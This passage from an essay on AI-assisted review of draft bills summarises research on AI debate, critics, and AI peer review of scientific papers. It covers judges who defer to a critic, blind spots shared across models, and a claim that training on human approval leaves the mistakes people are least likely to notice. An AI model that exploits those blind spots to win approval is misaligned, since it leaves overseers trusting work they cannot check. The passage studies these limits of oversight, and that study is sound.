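In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. These judges also checked less when they had a critic. Among one judge's correct verdicts, Elasky and colleagues found evidence of independent checking in 67% to 82% of those reached without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of those reached with one. That judge treated the critic's opinion as testimony to summarise instead of a claim to check. People who start from an AI's code review seem to make a similar mistake.

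Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing the later rebuttals had no measurable effect. A legislature might therefore get most of the gain from a single independent critique, which takes less time to read than a full debate.

The two papers agree more than their headline results suggest, because in both the help came from the case against a wrong answer. Recchia and colleagues always showed arguments for both sides, while Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the solution. An objection gives the judge more information when the critic could have agreed instead. If a lawyer asks an AI for the strongest objection to every bill, it will produce one for good bills too.

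The study shows that debate can help some AI judges with problems that have checkable answers. It included only five pairs of models, and Elasky and colleagues say it is still a hypothesis that the benefit carries over to open-ended work. Flaws in a draft flood bill are harder to demonstrate than bugs in a program, because a critic can offer an input that makes the program fail but can't run the bill for ten years to see what happens.

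### Judgment and shared mistakes

Splitting a bill into small questions doesn't make them all easy. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about AI systems that do safety research, but it applies to legislation too. According to the paper, existing methods assume a person can answer each small question clearly and correctly. Experts will still disagree on some of those questions. For the flood bill, one might be how many families will apply for grants. Splitting the task is still useful if these questions are easier to judge than the whole bill, but researchers don't yet know how often that is true.

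The other difficulty is combining the answers. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each suggest an AI system is safe. Together they look like strong evidence, but they can all be wrong if they rest on the same mistaken assumption. The flood bill might come with estimates of its cost, the number of homes repaired and its effect on insurance prices. If the AI based them all on one flood forecast, the lawyer would learn nothing about whether the forecast is right by checking that the estimates fit together.

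The same problem limits what a legislature gains by adding more AI critics. Suppose three critics each miss 30% of the flaws in a bill. If their misses were unrelated, only 2.7% of flaws would get past all three. But suppose all three miss the same one flaw in five, and each also misses an eighth of the rest. Each critic still misses 30%, but about 20% of the flaws now get past all three.

AI systems may share more blind spots than people do because developers train them on similar data in similar ways. Bowkis and colleagues add that training an AI on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that people are least likely to notice. They mention a partial remedy, which is to have the AI point out the important decisions it made. For a bill, the AI could list the places where it chose, say, a grant over a tax credit, so that a lawyer could look at those choices first. They doubt that better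 review tools like this will be enough by themselves.

### AI reviews of scientific papers

Some of the measurements closest to what a legislature would want to know come from reviews of scientific papers. Like draft laws, papers are long, experts disagree about them, and their importance may not be clear for years. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in Nature and related journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. This method doesn't require a right answer about the paper as a whole.

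GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of all three, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. About a quarter of the problems they raised were ones no human reviewer had mentioned.

The comparison may make the AI look better than it is, because the AI could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers made nearly nine on average. The reviewers would probably also have scored higher if they had been limited to their best five.

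The study also gives some direct evidence of shared blind spots. Different AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for human reviewers, even though three companies had built the AI models. A panel of AI reviewers would therefore add less variety than a panel of people. Kim and colleagues identified 16 weaknesses that recurred in the AI reviews but not in the human ones. The AI reviewers often misunderstood the accepted methods of a specialised field, lost track of material spread across a long paper and its supplementary files, and exaggerated minor faults. Losing track would be especially harmful in a bill where clauses 40 pages apart contradict each other. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may make these mistakes less often.

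The scientists spent 469 hours rating the criticisms, or about nine and a half minutes on each. At that pace, a lawyer would need nearly five hours to check 30 objections to the flood bill, longer than it takes to read the bill once. Many contradictions between clauses would be quicker to confirm than a fault in a scientific method, but a tool that raised many trivial objections could still take the lawyer's whole day.

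Kim and colleagues measured the quality of the criticisms, not whether an editor who read them made better decisions. A legislature could test that more directly by planting contradictions and wrong citations in draft bills, then counting how many its lawyers catch with and without an AI critic. The legislature would know the right answers for the planted errors, but not for policy questions such as whether to pay people to rebuild on a flood plain.
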